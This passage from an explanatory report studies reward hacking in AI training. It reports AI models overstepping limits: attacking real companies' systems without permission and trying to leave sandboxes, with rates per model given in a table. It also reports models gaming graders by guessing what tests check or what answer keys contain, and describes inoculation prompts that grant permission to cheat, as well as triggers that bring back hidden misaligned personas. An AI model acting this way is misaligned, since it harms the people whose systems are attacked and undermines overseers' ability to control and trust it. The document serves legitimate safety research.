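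When the last thing the model had read was a reminder about which systems it could attack, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When it had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped at once in only 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The model could evidently understand the limit, but its own continued work soon weakened the reminder's effect.

The behavior in these incidents looks most like a drive to finish the task. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assignments or tried to evade oversight, which gives little support to the idea of a broad shift in character. The drive also varied between models. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. That fell to 23% when a notice on the company's system prohibited access, and to zero when the user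 prohibited it. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its impossible task eight times, but the command to do so did not work.

A tendency to satisfy graders may also have contributed. In Mythos 5's training, a classifier flagged about 2–3% of episodes for milder biased reasoning. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests would not check for a violation, and in another 16% it guessed what the answer key contained. However, the overall rate of biased reasoning did not rise during training, which suggests that training did not consistently reward it.

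Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking in training was the main cause of the differences it found between models in attempts to leave a sandbox. It has better evidence about a remedy it uses in training, which is to give the model some deliberately impossible tasks and reward it only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early tasks of this kind and another without them. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable, but now considers that a mistake.

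In a later experiment, Anthropic continued training from a checkpoint partway through Mythos 5's training, using a wider range of these tasks. On a 1-to-10 scale of the severity of biased reasoning, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the version trained on the extra tasks 2.8, and the released model 4.1. Because the last two both came from that checkpoint, this is fairly good evidence that training can weaken the tendency to press on. However, Anthropic was assessing its own models and relied heavily on language models as judges. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

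### Giving permission to cheat

Finding every flawed training environment is difficult, so researchers have also tried to change what a model learns from the ones that remain. In *inoculation prompting*, the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, and developers leave this request out when they use the trained model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking for code that works only on the supplied test cases.

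In the sorting task, this would make a table of three hard-coded answers what the programmer had requested, so the same code would count as faithful completion. Training would then reward the model for following an unusual instruction instead of for disregarding an ordinary one.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists such prompts at several levels of permission. The most permissive prompt asks the model to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", on the grounds that this will help test the training environments. The strictest describes serious reward hacking as something only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would do.

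MacDiarmid and colleagues found that strict warnings against cheating during training led to much more misalignment, while permission to cheat led to much less. Dubiński and colleagues put the reduction from such permission, called inoculation, at 75–90%. The experiments with stricter prompts showed that forbidding cheating can reduce it after training. But if a model is rewarded for cheating in training despite a ban, training reinforces breaking the rule as well as using the shortcut. According to The Decoder, Anthropic already uses inoculation in training Claude, in case some reward hacks go unnoticed.

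Inoculation has at least two possible explanations. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that it breaks an association between cheating and other bad behaviour that the model learned from human writing. Alternatively, the model may learn to misbehave only when the training prompt, or a similar one, is present. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that produced the bad behaviour more strongly before training also worked better as inoculation. This fits either explanation, because when a prompt already produces the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it usually behaves.

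The permission may need to be part of the training request itself. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) instead trained models on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. When the models then learned to cheat on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a related method that teaches the distinction earlier in training. After training on risky advice, the misalignment rate on questions similar to the training data was 0.21 with the method and 0.49 without it. On other questions, it was 0.17 with the method and 0.41 without it. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about as well on the others.

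### Misbehaviour behind a trigger

Dubiński and colleagues found that several remedies, including inoculation, can leave a model with *conditional misalignment*, meaning it behaves well in ordinary tests but badly when the prompt resembles its training.

When GPT-4o was trained on ordinary helpful answers mixed with 20% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of general questions. The rate rose to 22% when a system prompt asked for the answer in the form of a Python string. Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful examples instead reduced the rate with the Python prompt to about 0.4%, which was still ten times the rate without it.

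Inoculation left triggers that were harder to predict. After training on one set of examples, GPT-4.1 claimed to be Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions in a particular format. The researchers repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten attempts, this suppressed the persona when the test had no system prompt. When the test included the instruction, the persona returned in nearly every answer, more often than without inoculation. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought it back at a substantial rate in some models.

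*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were stronger triggers when the internal activity they produced was closer to that of the inoculation prompt, and that similarity of wording alone was a weaker predictor. A developer who searches for triggers by rephrasing the inoculation prompt could therefore miss some. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible fix, which is to train the inoculated model to give its usual harmless answers even when the inoculation prompt is present.

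These experiments mostly used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples, many of them written by another model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 12% of the time, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers. Including written reasoning also helped, with DeepSeek-V3.1 at 3%, compared with 18% in an earlier experiment without reasoning. Both differences may help explain why inoculation worked well for MacDiarmid and colleagues, but neither eliminated the problem.

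Qi and colleagues' model might misbehave around graders because it aims for a high score. Conditional misalignment offers another explanation, that the model has a broadly bad character which appears only when something reminds it of graded tasks. A grader that rewards honesty could help distinguish the two, because only a reward seeker should become honest in response. Højmark and colleagues' late o3 checkpoint did, and the same method could be used on Qi and colleagues' model.

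### Do these results apply to released models?

Experiments that train a model mostly to cheat show what reward hacking can cause, but none of them shows how much exposure it takes to change a model's aims. Released models usually get much less exposure, though they do get some. ITmedia reports that in February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. A review that began in April found problems in more than 10% of the environments Anthropic was using in training, including opportunities for reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors.

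The o3 checkpoints come from a real developer's training, which makes them more realistic than models trained to cheat. But they had no safety training, so their rates do not apply to the o3 that people used. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b is a released model, and it already favoured the grader by an average of 33 points on one choice of programming style. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of only 2 points, but the documents described OpenAI's graders, which may have been less relevant to another company's model.

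Anthropic's simulations compare eight production models. The first column of results covers security exercises that could not be solved within the permitted scope. The second covers other programming tasks that could not be completed without crossing a sandbox boundary.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
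| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the security exercises, the models took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that some part of the situation was fake. But Mythos 5 had made the same claim when it attacked real systems, so models cannot be relied on to limit such actions to fake situations.

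The table gives little evidence that capability alone drives this behaviour. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable of the eight models, yet the model took harmful actions far less often than Mythos 5 and never tried to leave the sandbox. The models also differ in their training, so greater capability could still encourage this behaviour if better training offset the effect.

None of the studies varied capability while keeping everything else the same. The o3 checkpoints probably became more capable as training continued, but they also had more practice at satisfying graders, and either could explain the change. To separate the two, researchers could train smaller and larger models in the same flawed environments until they cheated equally often there, then use Højmark and colleagues' method to compare what they had learned. Satisfying a grader in a new situation requires some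 idea of what it rewards, so a larger model might learn to aim at satisfying graders while a smaller one learns only the habit of cheating.
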